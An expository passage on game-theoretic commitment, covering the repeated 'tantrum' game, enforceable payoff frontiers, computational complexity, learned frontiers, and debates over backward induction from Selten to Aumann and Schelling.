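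No method can guarantee a shortfall smaller than 1/T in every game. In one example, the leader earns 1 if it plays the top row and the follower plays the left column, and 0 otherwise. The follower gets ½ from that outcome, 1 from the top right, and 0 if the leader plays the bottom row. The threat value is 0, so the ceiling is 1 per round. But in the last round the follower can't be punished later, so it plays right whenever the top row is possible. The leader therefore earns nothing in that round, and its average over T rounds is at least 1/T below the ceiling.

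Finding the best commitment becomes much harder with three players. The first player commits, the second sees this and commits in turn, and the third replies to both. Collina and colleagues prove that unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can even approximate the first player's best average payoff over T rounds to within an error that shrinks like 1/T^(1/k), for any whole number k. (P = NP would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, which most computer scientists doubt.)

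The proof turns a known hard problem into a game. The problem is to decide whether half of a network's points can be chosen so that every link touches at least one of them. If such a set exists, the first player can earn 1 in every round of the game. If it doesn't, the third player always has a move that gives it a higher payoff than the one the first player wants, so the first player's average stays below 1.

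The follower's best reply may be hard to find even with only two players. Collina and colleagues describe a leader whose rule is short and quick to run. The leader treats the follower's first T − 1 moves as a colouring of a network in which linked points must have different colours, and is more likely to reward the follower in the last round if the colouring uses fewer colours. To reply optimally, the follower would have to find the smallest possible number of colours, which is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. A leader therefore can't count on an optimal reply to such a rule. The sorted sequence avoids this difficulty because the follower can check round by round that obeying is best.

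### Game trees and the payoff frontier

Many games don't repeat the same round. A *game tree* represents such a game by drawing every position as a point and every move as a branch to the next position. Backward induction solves a tree for players without commitment, carrying only one pair of payoffs back from each position. Finding a leader's best commitment requires more information, because the leader may want to make the same position very bad for the follower, as a punishment, or good enough that the follower will go there willingly.

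The solution is to store a curve for each position. For every payoff the leader might promise the follower from that position onward, the curve gives the most the leader can get while keeping the promise. Joshua Letchford and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in 2010, Bošanský and colleagues made the computation faster, and Ling and colleagues named the curve the *enforceable payoff frontier*.

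The computation works backward from the end of the game. At each ending, the frontier is a single point, given by the two players' payoffs. Where the leader moves, it can pick any next position or randomize among them, so the frontier there is the *upper envelope* of the frontiers of the next positions, which is the lowest curve that lies on or above all of them and never bends upward.

At each of its turns, the follower will choose a move only if the payoff promised for that move is at least what the follower could get from its best alternative if the leader then punished it as harshly as possible. The leader therefore first discards all promises below that level, then takes the upper envelope of the rest.

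### Two rounds worked by hand

A two-round tantrum game with a price of 1.5 and g = c = d = 1 is short enough to solve this way. Each point lists the follower's payoff first and the leader's second, counting only payoffs from that position onward.

After a refusal in round 2, the leader can let it pass, which gives (0, 0), or punish, which gives (−1, −1). By randomizing, it can reach every point on the line between them, where both players get the same payoff. If the follower pays, it gets −1.5 and the leader gets 1. But a follower who refuses can lose at most 1, so the leader must discard every promised follower payoff below −1, including the one from payment. The frontier for round 2 is therefore the line from (−1, −1) to (0, 0).

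In round 1, a payment adds (−1.5, 1) to every point on the round 2 frontier, giving a payment line from (−2.5, 0) to (−1.5, 1). If the follower refuses, the leader can punish or not in each of the two rounds, so the possible payoffs form a line from (−2, −2) to (0, 0). Refusing gives the follower at least −2, so the leader cuts off the part of the payment line that gives the follower less, leaving the segment from (−2, 0.5) to (−1.5, 1).

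The upper envelope of the two lines rises from (−2, 0.5) to (−1.5, 1), then falls to (0, 0). At its highest point, the leader gets 1. The leader finds the strategy by working forward from that point, which lies on the payment line, where the follower pays once and gets 0 afterwards. The leader therefore asks for a payment in round 1 and nothing in round 2, and threatens to punish in both rounds.

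The general limit of nd/q would allow one and a third payments here, but the cut in round 2 removes the extra third, so the frontier method needs no separate rule for the end of the game.

### A leader who can recommend moves

The sloping part of the frontier between (−1.5, 1) and (0, 0) assumes the leader can tell the follower what to do. At a promise of −1, for example, the leader draws lots and recommends paying with probability two thirds and refusing with probability one third, so on average the follower loses 1 and the leader gains two thirds.

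Without recommendations, the leader can't do this. It moves only after a refusal, so it can't tell the follower the result of the draw before the follower decides. The follower makes the same move whenever it faces the same history, and the leader has to take the higher of the two lines at each promise instead of joining them. The frontier then jumps. At a promise of −1.5 the leader still gets 1, but at −1 it can keep the promise only by letting the follower refuse and punishing it once, which gives the leader −1.

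| Promise to the follower | Leader's best with recommendations | Leader's best without |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 0.67 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The highest point is the same in both columns, so recommendations add nothing if the two-round game stands alone. They matter if it is part of a larger game. Suppose the follower could avoid the two-round game by paying a fee of 1 to someone else beforehand. The leader would then have to promise the follower a payoff of at least −1, and could collect two thirds of a payment on average with recommendations but nothing without them.

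In the example from Bošanský and colleagues, recommendations raise the leader's payoff from 1 to 1.5 in the same way. The follower can secure 2 by leaving early. If it stays, one outcome gives the leader 2 and the follower 1, and another gives the leader 1 and the follower 3. Only the second is good enough to keep the follower in the game, but a fair draw between them gives the follower exactly 2 on average and the leader 1.5.

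A leader who makes no recommendations can still gain by randomising over its own moves. Chen, Deng and Li (2022), in *Optimal Private Payoff Manipulation against Commitment in Extensive-form Games*, give a small game tree in which the leader gets 2 from the best commitment to a fixed move, but 2.8 from committing to one move with probability 3/5 and another with probability 2/5.

### Which games a computer can solve

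Recommendations also make the computation easier, because joined-up frontiers are curves made of straight pieces, while frontiers with jumps can be awkward to combine. In the table, "fast" means that computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the tree. The results come from Bošanský and colleagues and from earlier work by Letchford and Conitzer.

| Kind of game tree | Without recommendations | With recommendations |
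|---|---|---|
| Players take turns, no chance events | Fast | Fast |
| Players take turns, with chance events | NP-hard | Fast |
| Players sometimes move simultaneously | NP-hard | Fast |

The hardness proofs for chance events and for simultaneous moves start from the knapsack problem, the problem of choosing which items to pack into a bag of limited size. For games with chance events, Bošanský and colleagues also give a fast method that comes as close to the optimum as the user wants, though closer approximations take more computing time.

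An algorithm that is fast relative to the size of the game tree can still take too long if the tree is huge. The tree for a ten-round tantrum game has 59,049 endings, and each extra round triples that number. But if payoffs add up across rounds, all that matters for the rest of the game is which round it is and whose turn it is to move, and ten rounds have only 20 such situations.

The method Zhang and colleagues published in 2024 works directly on this shorter description, for games in which players take turns, with or without chance events. Their example is a game in which players remove one or two matches from a pile. The number of matches left and the player to move describe the position completely, but the tree grows exponentially with the size of the pile. Full frontiers can have exponentially many corners even in the short description, so the algorithm never computes them completely.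 It searches for the corners that the optimal commitment uses and stores the results it will need again.

### Learning the frontier with a neural network

Ling and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate the frontiers when a game is too big for exact methods. For the tantrum game, the network takes as input how many times each of the three outcomes has happened so far and which player moves next. It outputs eight points, and joining these with straight lines gives the estimated frontier.

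During training, the program compares the network's frontier for a position with the one that the cutting and joining steps produce from the network's frontiers for the next positions, then adjusts the network to reduce the difference. In long games, the network learns nothing useful about early positions until its frontiers for later ones are roughly right, so the researchers trained it on positions near the end first and worked backwards.

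They tested it on their 25-round games at five fixed prices. Each game has more than 10¹² positions, but its simple structure makes it possible to compute the exact optimum for comparison. The learned commitments came close to this optimum, while the subgame perfect equilibrium gives the leader 0. The learned commitments also did well in a game on a grid, where each player wants a different resource and the players pool what they collect. The leader can threaten to go on strike if the follower doesn't go to the squares the leader recommends. The learned strategies clearly beat a leader who simply gathered its own resource and let the follower respond.

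Small errors in a frontier can cause large losses, and Ling and colleagues describe two ways this happens. Suppose a follower can leave, which gives it 0 and the leader −10, or stay. If it stays, the leader can choose an outcome that gives the leader 10 and the follower −1, or one that gives the leader −1 and the follower slightly less than 1. If the network estimates the follower's payoff from the second outcome as exactly 1, choosing each outcome with probability 1/2 appears to give the follower 0, just enough to make it stay, and the leader 4.5. In fact the follower would average slightly less than 0, so it leaves and the leader gets −10. The leader has made an *unfulfillable promise*, since nothing it could do would give the follower a payoff of 1.

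A *costly promise* is one that the leader can keep, but only by accepting a much lower payoff than the network estimated. If the same example also had an ending that gave the follower exactly 1 and the leader −30, the leader could keep its promise, but the draw that seemed to be worth 4.5 would be worth −10.

Ling and colleagues rule out unfulfillable promises by restricting the network's frontier to payoffs between what the follower would get under the harshest treatment and what it would get if both players did everything for its benefit. In the tantrum game both limits are easy to work out, since the lower is a punishment in every remaining round and the upper is no punishment. Where the limits are unknown, cautious estimates still ensure that the follower will want to obey.

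Promises that lower the leader's own payoff require accurate training. Even a large error over a tiny range of promises hardly changes the average error, so a frontier's accuracy is measured by its largest error at any promise. In practice, training minimized squared errors at the corners, which also keeps the largest error small. If every frontier is within ε of the one computed from the next positions, the leader loses at most 2εD, where D is the greatest number of moves in the game. A 25-round tantrum game has up to 50 moves, so with an error of 0.01 at every position the leader could lose up to one unit, the value of a whole payment.

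In games with varying payoffs, the network fell short of the optimum mainly when the games were long. In short games it came close to the optimum on 100 new sets of payoffs, even when Ling and colleagues raised the average price and the average gain from 2 to 5, well outside most of its training data. They attribute the worse results in longer games to more complicated frontiers. This is plausible, because a frontier can have as many corners as there are endings below it, and the network had only eight points to represent it.

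### Newer algorithms and the value of memory

Recent work has concentrated on games described by states, where the leader's strategy can depend on the current state alone or also on how the players reached it. *Value-Set Iteration* (2025) covers games with several players and no last round. Like the frontier method, it stores a set of achievable payoffs for each state instead of one value. The paper shows that strategies that depend only on the state can fall short of the optimum, and that even the best of them is intractable to compute. Letting strategies depend on history solves both problems.

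The tantrum game is an extreme case. A leader whose strategy can depend only on the round number can't treat a follower who has refused before differently from one who has always paid. That leader collects nothing, for the same reason as a leader who vows to punish every refusal. If the leader can also remember whether the follower has ever refused, it can collect its three payments.

*On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games* (2025) compares planning methods whose leader can use the full history with a method whose leader can use only the current state. It also tests two older exact methods. One solves a linear program for each follower strategy, and the other puts all strategies into a single large optimisation problem. Both became intractable as the games got longer, because the number of history-dependent strategies grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

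### When the leader doesn't know the follower's payoffs

All these methods need the follower's payoffs as input, and a follower may benefit from hiding them. Chen and colleagues study a follower who can report false payoffs to a leader, who then computes its best commitment from the report. In one of their examples, the follower gets 3 if it is honest and 4 if it lies.

The follower gains even more by lying in the ten-round tantrum game. If it convinces the leader that each payment costs it 6 instead of 3, a leader that doesn't randomize its demands will ask for one payment instead of three. If it claims a cost above 10, the leader will ask for nothing. Chen and colleagues prove that when the leader commits to fixed moves, a lying follower can bring about any outcome that gives the leader at least what it could guarantee itself whatever the follower did. In the tantrum game that guarantee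 is 0, so a lying follower never has to pay.

The follower can also mislead a leader who tries to learn its payoffs by playing. Collina and colleagues give a pricing game in which a seller can charge 1 or give a product away in each round. One type of customer values the product at 1 and another at almost nothing. The first type can imitate the second and wait for free products, so the seller can't tell them apart. A seller who knew the customer's type could commit to always charging the first type 1, or to charging the second type 1 with the same small probability in every round. Collina and colleagues show that no learning rule can guarantee the seller much more than half of what the commitment for the customer's type would earn, whichever type that is.

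*Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) studies a leader who adapts over T rounds to a follower of unknown type. Computing the leader's best plan takes time that grows exponentially with T, so the paper also develops two faster heuristics.

The follower may also be the one who learns, adjusting its moves according to how well each has done so far instead of working out its best reply to the leader's whole plan. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) reviews what is known about exploiting such a follower. Against some simple learning rules, a leader can earn more than the best single-round commitment would give it, by an amount that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. It can't do this against a follower with the stronger property of *no swap regret*, which means that the follower would have gained almost nothing, on average, by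 consistently replacing any one of its moves with another.

Neither kind of follower would keep paying in the tantrum game. Both judge each move by its payoff in the round when they make it, so paying always looks worse than refusing. The leader threatens to punish a refusal in later rounds, but this has no effect on a follower who doesn't connect the punishment to the refusal.

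## Why subgame perfection leaves the leader with nothing

A follower who looks ahead perfectly will refuse to pay a leader who cannot commit, because it can work out that the leader will not punish. It refuses even though it can connect a punishment with an earlier refusal. In a finite game whose players see every earlier move, backward induction finds exactly the subgame perfect equilibria, as Kamiński explains in *Backward Induction* (2017), so the proof can start from the last round.

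### The proof

Suppose the follower has just refused in round 10 of the running example. The leader gets 0 from the round if it lets the refusal pass and −1 if it punishes. The first nine rounds can go in 3⁹ = 19,683 ways, but the leader's current move can't change its total from those rounds. The leader therefore lets the refusal pass after every one of these histories. The follower foresees this and refuses, because it would lose 3 by paying and loses 0 by refusing. Round 10 adds 0 to both players' totals, whatever happened before it.

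Now suppose the follower refuses in round 9. Punishing immediately lowers the leader's payoff by 1, so it is worthwhile only if it raises later payoffs by more than 1. Only round 10 remains, and the leader gets 0 there whether or not it punishes. The leader therefore does not punish, so the follower refuses, and round 9 also adds 0 to both totals. The same reasoning applies to round 8, then round 7, and so on back to round 1.

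In general, suppose that both players get 0 in rounds t + 1 to n whatever happens up to round t. After a refusal in round t, the leader gets −c from carrying out the threat and 0 from not carrying it out. Anticipating the leader's choice, the follower compares −q from complying with 0 from refusing. If c and q are above 0, each player has a single best move at every point, so the game has a single subgame perfect equilibrium. Randomizing doesn't help, since a player who strictly prefers one move has no reason to mix it with another.

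As in the one-round game, the size of the punishment does not matter, and neither does the leader's gain g from a payment or the number of rounds. A larger g gives the leader no reason to punish, because no later payment depends on whether it punishes. Extra rounds only make the chain of reasoning longer. In a game of 1,000 rounds, a committed leader would collect 333 payments and a leader without commitment none.

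The argument relies on the last round having only one equilibrium. If it had several, the leader could make the choice among them depend on earlier moves, so the players could no longer treat each round separately.

### The same threat as a Nash equilibrium

The committed leader's plan is still part of a Nash equilibrium when the leader cannot commit. Suppose the leader uses the grim plan with three demands and lets refusals pass once it has received the three payments. The follower plans to pay in rounds 1 to 3 and refuse from then on, and to keep refusing if it ever misses one of the three payments. The follower loses 9, and would lose at least 10 under any other plan. The leader gets 3 and cannot get more by changing only its own plan, because it moves only after the refusals in rounds 4 to 10, where it would lose 1 by punishing and gain nothing in return.

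Similar plans with zero, one or two demands are also Nash equilibria. Nash equilibrium therefore allows any number of payments from zero to three, while subgame perfection allows only zero.

The plan with three payments violates subgame perfection at every position where it requires a punishment. Only three of these positions are one step off the path: the leader's move after a refusal in round 1, in round 2 after one payment, or in round 3 after two payments. From each of them, the follower will refuse in all remaining rounds whatever the leader does, so the leader would lose 10, 9 or 8 by carrying out the plan and nothing by giving up. The plan requires a punishment at 28,431 of the 29,524 positions where the leader might have to move, and play reaches none of those 28,431 if both players keep to their plans. At the other 1,093, which all follow three opening payments, the leader lets the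 refusal pass, as it would in the subgame perfect equilibrium.

Kamiński gives a Cold War example with the same structure. An American threat to answer a Soviet attack on Western Europe with nuclear weapons deters the attack, even though the United States would prefer to respond with conventional weapons if the attack came.

### What changes with the leader's own cost

The leader's own loss from a punishment, c, did not affect a committed leader's income. Without commitment, the outcome depends on whether c is positive, zero or negative. The table shows the running example for different values of c, leaving out randomised strategies.

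| Leader's loss from one punishment (c) | Subgame perfect play | Leader's total | Follower's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No payments, no punishments | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | No payments, no punishments | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | Several outcomes, with up to three payments | 0 to 3 | −10 to 0 |
| −0.2 | No payments, a punishment every round | 2 | −10 |

When c = 0, the leader is indifferent between punishing and not punishing after every refusal. The plan that failed at 28,431 positions now fails at none, so the commitment outcome, with its three payments, is subgame perfect. The outcome with no payments is also subgame perfect, because an indifferent leader can also choose never to punish.

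The three payments disappear for any c above 0. At c = 0.001, ten punishments would cost the leader only 0.01 in total, while it could collect 3 if the follower believed the threat. But in round 10 the leader still prefers losing nothing to losing 0.001, and the whole argument follows from that preference. This jump at c = 0 makes the result fragile in practice, because the follower has to be certain that c is above 0. Reputation models assume the follower has some doubt about this.

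A leader with c below 0 enjoys punishing, so it is certain to punish every refusal. Its threats still fail when q is above d. In round 10 the follower loses 3 by paying and 1 by refusing, so it refuses and the leader punishes. This happens whatever the players did earlier, so paying in round 9 would not spare the follower the punishment in round 10. The follower therefore refuses in round 9 too and, by the same reasoning, in every earlier round. The leader punishes ten times and never gets a payment.

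This leader also needs commitment, but to a promise not to punish. With c = −0.2, it gets 2 from ten punishments. If it could bind itself to leave the follower alone after three payments, it would get 3, and the follower would lose 9 instead of 10. If a single punishment cost the follower more than a payment, the follower would pay in every round without any promise.

### Selten's chain store

In 1978 Reinhard Selten, who had introduced subgame perfection in 1965, published a game in which he would not have followed it himself. A chain store has a branch in each of 20 towns. In one town after another, a local competitor decides whether to open a rival shop. If the competitor stays out, it gets 1 and the store gets 5 in that town. If it enters, the store can cooperate, which gives each of them 2, or start a price war, which gives both 0. Everyone sees all earlier decisions, and the store's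 total payoff is the sum of what it gets in the 20 towns.

If we subtract 2 from every payoff, this game closely resembles the tantrum game. Staying out is then a payment in which the competitor loses 1 and the store gains 3, and in a price war each of them loses 2. The store faces a new competitor in every round, so it cannot threaten any one of them with a long punishment, but it doesn't need to because a competitor loses more from a single price war than from staying out. A store that could commit to fighting every entrant would keep all 20 competitors out and earn 100 in the original payoffs.

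Suppose the store cannot commit. If the competitor in the last town enters, the store gets 2 by cooperating and 0 by fighting, so it would cooperate, and the competitor therefore enters. A fight in town 19 could not change this, so the store would cooperate there too. By backward induction, the same holds in every earlier town, so all 20 competitors enter and the store earns 40.

Selten compared this induction theory with a deterrence theory, in which the store fights any entrant until near the end. Suppose it fights in the first 17 towns and cooperates in the last three. If the first 17 competitors expect a fight and stay out, it earns 17 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 91. Even if ten of them enter and face price wars before the other seven stay out, it earns 7 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 41, still more than under induction.

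*Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) uses a version with two towns to show why the store's threat would not deter perfect reasoners. The store warns the first competitor that it will fight in order to scare off the second. The first competitor can reply that the store and the second competitor will both know their encounter is the store's last. With nobody left to deter, the store will cooperate there whatever it did in the first town.

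Selten found no mistake in this reasoning. In a passage that *Isomorphic Strategy Spaces in Game Theory* (2013) quotes, he called only the induction theory "game theoretically correct" but found the deterrence theory "much more convincing". He added that he had met nobody who said they would act on induction. *A Resolution of the Centipede Paradox* (Kaneko and Ishikawa, 2023) quotes him as saying that he would follow the deterrence theory himself if he had to play the store. In his experience, people with mathematical training accepted the argument's logic but would not let it guide their behavior.

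*The Chain Store Paradox* concludes that explaining human behaviour in such games seems to require a theory of limited rationality, and proposes one with three levels of decision. At the level of routine, people rely on past experience with situations that seem similar. At the level of imagination, they picture how events might unfold after each choice. At the level of reasoning, they analyse a simplified model with explicit assumptions. The levels can lead to different choices, and a person settles on one of them by routine. A store manager could therefore find no fault in the induction argument and still fight the first entrant.

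Selten thought that additional motives arising during play could explain cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, but he found this kind of explanation less satisfactory for the chain store game. His theory of levels explains why people disregard a valid argument, but it gives no reason to doubt that perfectly rational players would follow it.

### A punishment that should never happen

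Other critics did doubt backward induction, because it requires the follower to predict the leader's later moves in the same way after every history, including histories that the theory rules out. Suppose the follower refuses in round 1 of the tantrum game and the leader punishes it. A leader who reasoned by backward induction would never punish, so the follower has to make sense of the punishment before it moves in round 2.

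The follower could treat the punishment as a slip and refuse again, or it could conclude that the leader is the kind of player who punishes. Suppose it now expects the leader to punish each later refusal with probability p, and to leave it alone after an agreed number of payments. Nine rounds remain, so refusing throughout would cost the follower 9p on average. It is willing to make one payment if p is at least 1/3, two if p is at least 2/3, and three if p is 1. The punishment cost the leader 1, so two later payments would more than cover it. If the leader expects the follower to reason like this, it is better off punishing in round 1, even if it would never punish in round 10.

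*Heterogeneously Perceived Incentives in Dynamic Environments* (2021) describes these reactions as two general ways of revising beliefs. A player who sees an unexpected move can look for a reason behind it, even if that means giving up the belief that everyone is rational and that everyone believes this. The player can also treat the move as a mistake with no bearing on future play, and continue to expect rational play. Backward induction corresponds to treating surprises as mistakes.

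Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, argued that players should be less certain of what others will do. Another player might slip, decide that a full analysis isn't worth the effort, or have a different idea of what is rational. Rosenthal proposed that each player assign a probability to every later move and work backward using those probabilities, as if chance made the moves.

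Rosenthal asked people to imagine choosing between taking x dollars and handing the decision to a second player, whom they knew only as a very sensible person. The second player could then choose either nothing for both players or a million dollars for the first player and one dollar for themselves. Anyone certain the second player would want the dollar should turn down any x below a million, but most of the people he asked would have accepted less.

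In the same paper, he introduced a game, now called the centipede, in which small doubts can have large effects. Two players take turns to stop the game or continue it. Continuing raises what both could get later, but each player would rather stop now than have the other stop at the next move. In Kaneko and Ishikawa's version with 100 moves, stopping at once gives each player 2 and continuing to the end gives each 202, but the player with the last move can get 203 by stopping there. By backward induction, the first player therefore stops at once.

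In his own shorter version, Rosenthal assumed that a player makes the better of two moves with probability 0.5 + 0.4D, up to a maximum of 1, where D is the difference in payoff. At the last move the difference is 1, so the player stops with probability 0.9. The player who moves just before that expects 8 from stopping and 7.3 from continuing, so stops with probability only 0.78. The probability of continuing rises as the calculation moves back through the game, and reaches 1 before the calculation gets to the first move.

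He expected doubts to build up in a similar way in the chain store game and keep out a large share of the competitors. The tantrum game shows that doubt helps the leader only under an additional assumption, that a punishment makes the follower expect more punishments, as in the calculation with p. With c = 1, his formula gives a 10 per cent chance that the leader will punish a refusal in round 10. The follower expects to lose 0.1 by refusing and 3 by paying, so it refuses. If that 10 per cent does not depend on earlier play, the same holds in every earlier round. The follower never pays, and the leader's occasional punishments lose it 1 on average over the ten rounds.

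### Does rationality imply backward induction?

Robert Aumann's *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995), the best-known defence of the theory, proves that if the players' rationality is common knowledge, the backward induction outcome follows in any game where players see all earlier moves. A fact is *common knowledge* if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. As *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) explains, his model consists of a set of possible states of the world. Each player knows its own strategy but may be unable to tell some of the states apart.

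The theorem depends on a demanding definition of rationality. Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, calls players *substantively rational* if they would choose rationally at every point where they might have to move, including points they know play will not reach. *Material rationality* covers only the points play reaches, and common knowledge of it does not lead to backward induction in every game.

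In the tantrum game, the leader can collect payments even when both players choose rationally at every point that play reaches. Suppose it is common knowledge that the leader has the grim plan with three demands and that the follower will obey. The follower pays in rounds 1 to 3 because refusing would leave it worse off. The leader moves only after the refusals in rounds 4 to 10, and it rationally does not punish them. The leader therefore collects three payments. Reducing that to zero requires the further assumption that the leader would also choose rationally after an early refusal, which never takes place.

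Ken Binmore attacked that assumption in *Rationality and Backward Induction*. He argued that a rational player stays on the predicted path because of what it thinks would happen if it left. But leaving would be irrational according to the theory, and the other players would be foolish to ignore this evidence when they plan their response. Aumann had insisted that his theorem does not cover what players would do off the path. Binmore replied that, in that case, it also cannot show that staying on the path is rational.

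He illustrated the point with a three-move centipede game in which the first player moves first and last. In one Nash equilibrium, the first player stops at once, and the second would continue with probability 1/3 if it got the chance. The first player is then indifferent between stopping and continuing, so if it did continue, the second player would have no reason to think it irrational. He argued that common knowledge of rationality does not rule out this equilibrium.

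Philip Reny reached a similar conclusion in two papers. Reny (1992), in *Rationality in Extensive-Form Games*, imagined a book called "Theory of Games" that any player could consult for the rational move, and asked whether it could ever recommend anything except backward induction. Reny (1995), in *Rational Behaviour in Extensive-Form Games*, then argued that rationality cannot remain a common belief throughout every possible play of a game. Even if all the players begin with this belief, some moves would destroy it, and a player who can make such a move may rationally depart from subgame perfect play. In the tantrum game, the obvious candidate for such a move is a punishment in round 1.

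Aumann replied that common knowledge in his theorem refers to the start of play, and that the critics' argument was unsound. He also proved the result for the centipede without using points off the path. The proof assumes common knowledge that everyone chooses rationally at the points reached, and looks at the last move that play could then reach. If this came after the first move of the game, the player moving just before it would know that the other player was about to stop, and would do better by stopping first, so play could not have got that far. The last move that play can reach is therefore the first move of the game, where the first player stops.

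This proof does not help with the tantrum game, as the example with three payments shows. In the centipede game, a player loses by letting the other stop first, and play reaches the point where it faces that loss. The leader in the tantrum game would lose by carrying out its threat only after a refusal, and the follower never refuses.

The disagreement is about what the players believe would happen after a departure from the path. Samet (2005), in *Counterfactuals in wonderland*, points out that players in Aumann's model stay on the path because each knows that, after any departure, everyone would follow backward induction from the new position. A leader who punished in round 1 would know in advance that the follower would go on refusing. Balkenborg and Winter, in *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction*, show that each player need only know that the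 others will be rational at later points, whatever they chose earlier. The follower may therefore decide that the leader was irrational in round 1, as long as it remains certain that the leader will be rational from round 2 onward.

The zero result requires people to stay certain of that after any number of punishments, but few would after several. Binmore later moved closer to Aumann, arguing in *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2012) that Aumann's claim is justified if one reinterprets "knowledge" suitably.

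Trockel (1986), in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited*, applied the same question to the chain store. Suppose seven competitors have entered and the store has fought all of them. If the next nine stay out, the store earns 9 × 5 = 45 from those towns alone, more than the 40 it would have earned by always cooperating. The eighth competitor can therefore see the seven price wars as rational. This holds only if later competitors do stay out, since otherwise the store has lost 14 by fighting and gained nothing in return.

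To make deterrence an equilibrium, Trockel changed the order of moves within each town. The store now chooses its response without knowing whether the competitor will enter, and the competitor chooses without seeing the response. He argued that this describes the same situation, since the response takes effect only after entry. Staying out for fear of a price war is then part of a *sequential equilibrium*, a refinement of subgame perfection that also specifies what players believe. He granted that the change makes the threat no more plausible in a single town, and that it becomes plausible only over many towns. But the store also no longer has to choose between a profit and a fight knowing that a competitor has entered. The leader in the tantrum game does face that choice, and backward induction begins there.

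### Choosing one rule for the whole game

Seven (2026), in *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games*, drops the idea that players decide afresh at each point. In a *Simple Nash Equilibrium*, each player has a general rule and chooses a single probability of following it, which applies to all of its decisions. Otherwise, the player does the opposite of what the rule prescribes. The players are in equilibrium if neither gains by changing its probability.

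Seven's concept can sustain punishments in a game with a known last round. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, played for H rounds without a leader, the rule is to cooperate until someone defects and to defect from then on. Ordinary backward induction rules out cooperation, starting with the last round. Under Seven's concept, a player who defects more often in the last round must also defect more often in the earlier ones. If a player departs from the rule only rarely, the first defection is about equally likely to fall in any round, so it leads to (H − 1)/2 rounds of punishment on average.

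Write T for the payoff from defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation and P for mutual defection. Full cooperation is then an equilibrium exactly when

(H − 1)(R − P) ≥ 2(T − R).

With the earlier payoffs, T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, this becomes 2(H − 1) ≥ 4, so three rounds are enough.

The tantrum game needs no such calculation. Seven notes that every Nash equilibrium made up of rules of this kind is also a Simple Nash Equilibrium. If the leader's rule is its grim plan and the follower's rule is to obey, the three payments survive however much a punishment lowers the leader's payoff. This is limited support for the threat, because the leader must choose its rule for the whole game before play starts, which is a form of commitment. A leader who could drop the rule after a refusal would do so, and the proof from round 10 backward would apply again.

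Seven's *Historical Equilibrium* addresses more directly what a player should infer from a surprise. Players choose complete plans and weights that link their moves to one another, and a player who observes a move revises its expectations about the rest of the other player's plan. In one three-move centipede game, the first player can stop at once and get 2. It continues instead, and the second player continues with probability 16/21. The first player then continues again with probability 1/2, although it would get 4 by stopping and only 3 by continuing. Its average payoff is 8/3. The result depends on how strongly the moves can influence one another, which the model limits. In another version, the first player gets 100 by stopping at once, and at the last move it would get 200 by stopping and 40 by continuing. The strongest link the model allows is then too weak to make the second player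 continue, so the first player stops at once.

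## How commitment differs from a credible threat

In everyday talk, a credible threat can be one that the threatener would want to carry out, or one that it would have no choice but to carry out. Subgame perfection tests only the first. A tantrum leader who loses 1 by punishing never wants to punish, so its threat fails the test. The leader may still be certain to punish if it has given up the ability to do anything else. Schelling (1960) used "credible" in this looser sense in *The Strategy of Conflict*, where he wrote of making a threat credible by becoming committed to it.

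### A game with an opening move

Commitment adds one move to the tantrum game, before round 1. The leader picks a rule for all ten rounds, and the follower sees it. A machine then makes the leader's moves by that rule, so only the follower has choices left.

Suppose the leader can pick any rule under which it demands a payment in each of the first few rounds and threatens grim punishment. The table shows the follower's best reply to each rule.

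| Payments demanded | Follower's best reply | Leader's total | Follower's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Refuse throughout, without punishment | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Pay once | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | Pay twice | 2 | −6 |
| 3 | Pay three times | 3 | −9 |
| 4 or more | Refuse from the start | −10 | −10 |

Backward induction starts with these replies and then moves back to the leader, who picks the rule with three payments. Three payments are therefore subgame perfect in the game with the opening move, while zero payments are subgame perfect in the game without it. The answers differ because the leader makes its last decision at a different time in each game. Schelling compared this to the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", which recognises that one party to an accident may have been able to prevent it for longer than the other. A committed leader leaves the follower with the last chance to avoid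 the punishments.

In the larger game, subgame perfection rules out the follower's empty threats. Suppose the follower vows to refuse whatever rule the leader picks. A best response for the leader is then to pick a rule without punishments, and both get 0. This is a Nash equilibrium, but it isn't subgame perfect, because a follower who faced the rule with three payments would lose 10 by keeping the vow and only 9 by paying.

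The follower could make its vow work by binding itself before the leader does. The leader would then gain nothing from a rule with punishments, since the follower would refuse anyway. Schelling argues more generally that a threat can't deter someone who is already committed, and that a threatener who goes ahead only guarantees damage to both sides.

### A different game or a different solution?

Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, thinks most game theorists would say that a leader who commits to a fixed action is simply playing a different game. This view needs no extra solution concept if subgame perfection gives the commitment payoff once the game has an opening move. Conitzer thinks the view gives up too much once the leader can also commit to random behaviour.

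He uses a small game in which both players move at once. The leader's payoff comes first.

| | Follower plays L | Follower plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays U | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader plays D | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

The leader gets 1 more from U than from D whatever the follower does. Without commitment, the leader plays U, the follower plays L, and each gets 1. If the leader can bind itself to D, the follower plays R and the leader gets 2. Just announcing that it will play D doesn't work, because the leader would switch to U for the extra 1 and the follower knows this. The leader can do better than 2 by binding itself to choose between U and D with a fair coin. The follower is then indifferent between L and R, and if it plays R, the leader averages 2.5.

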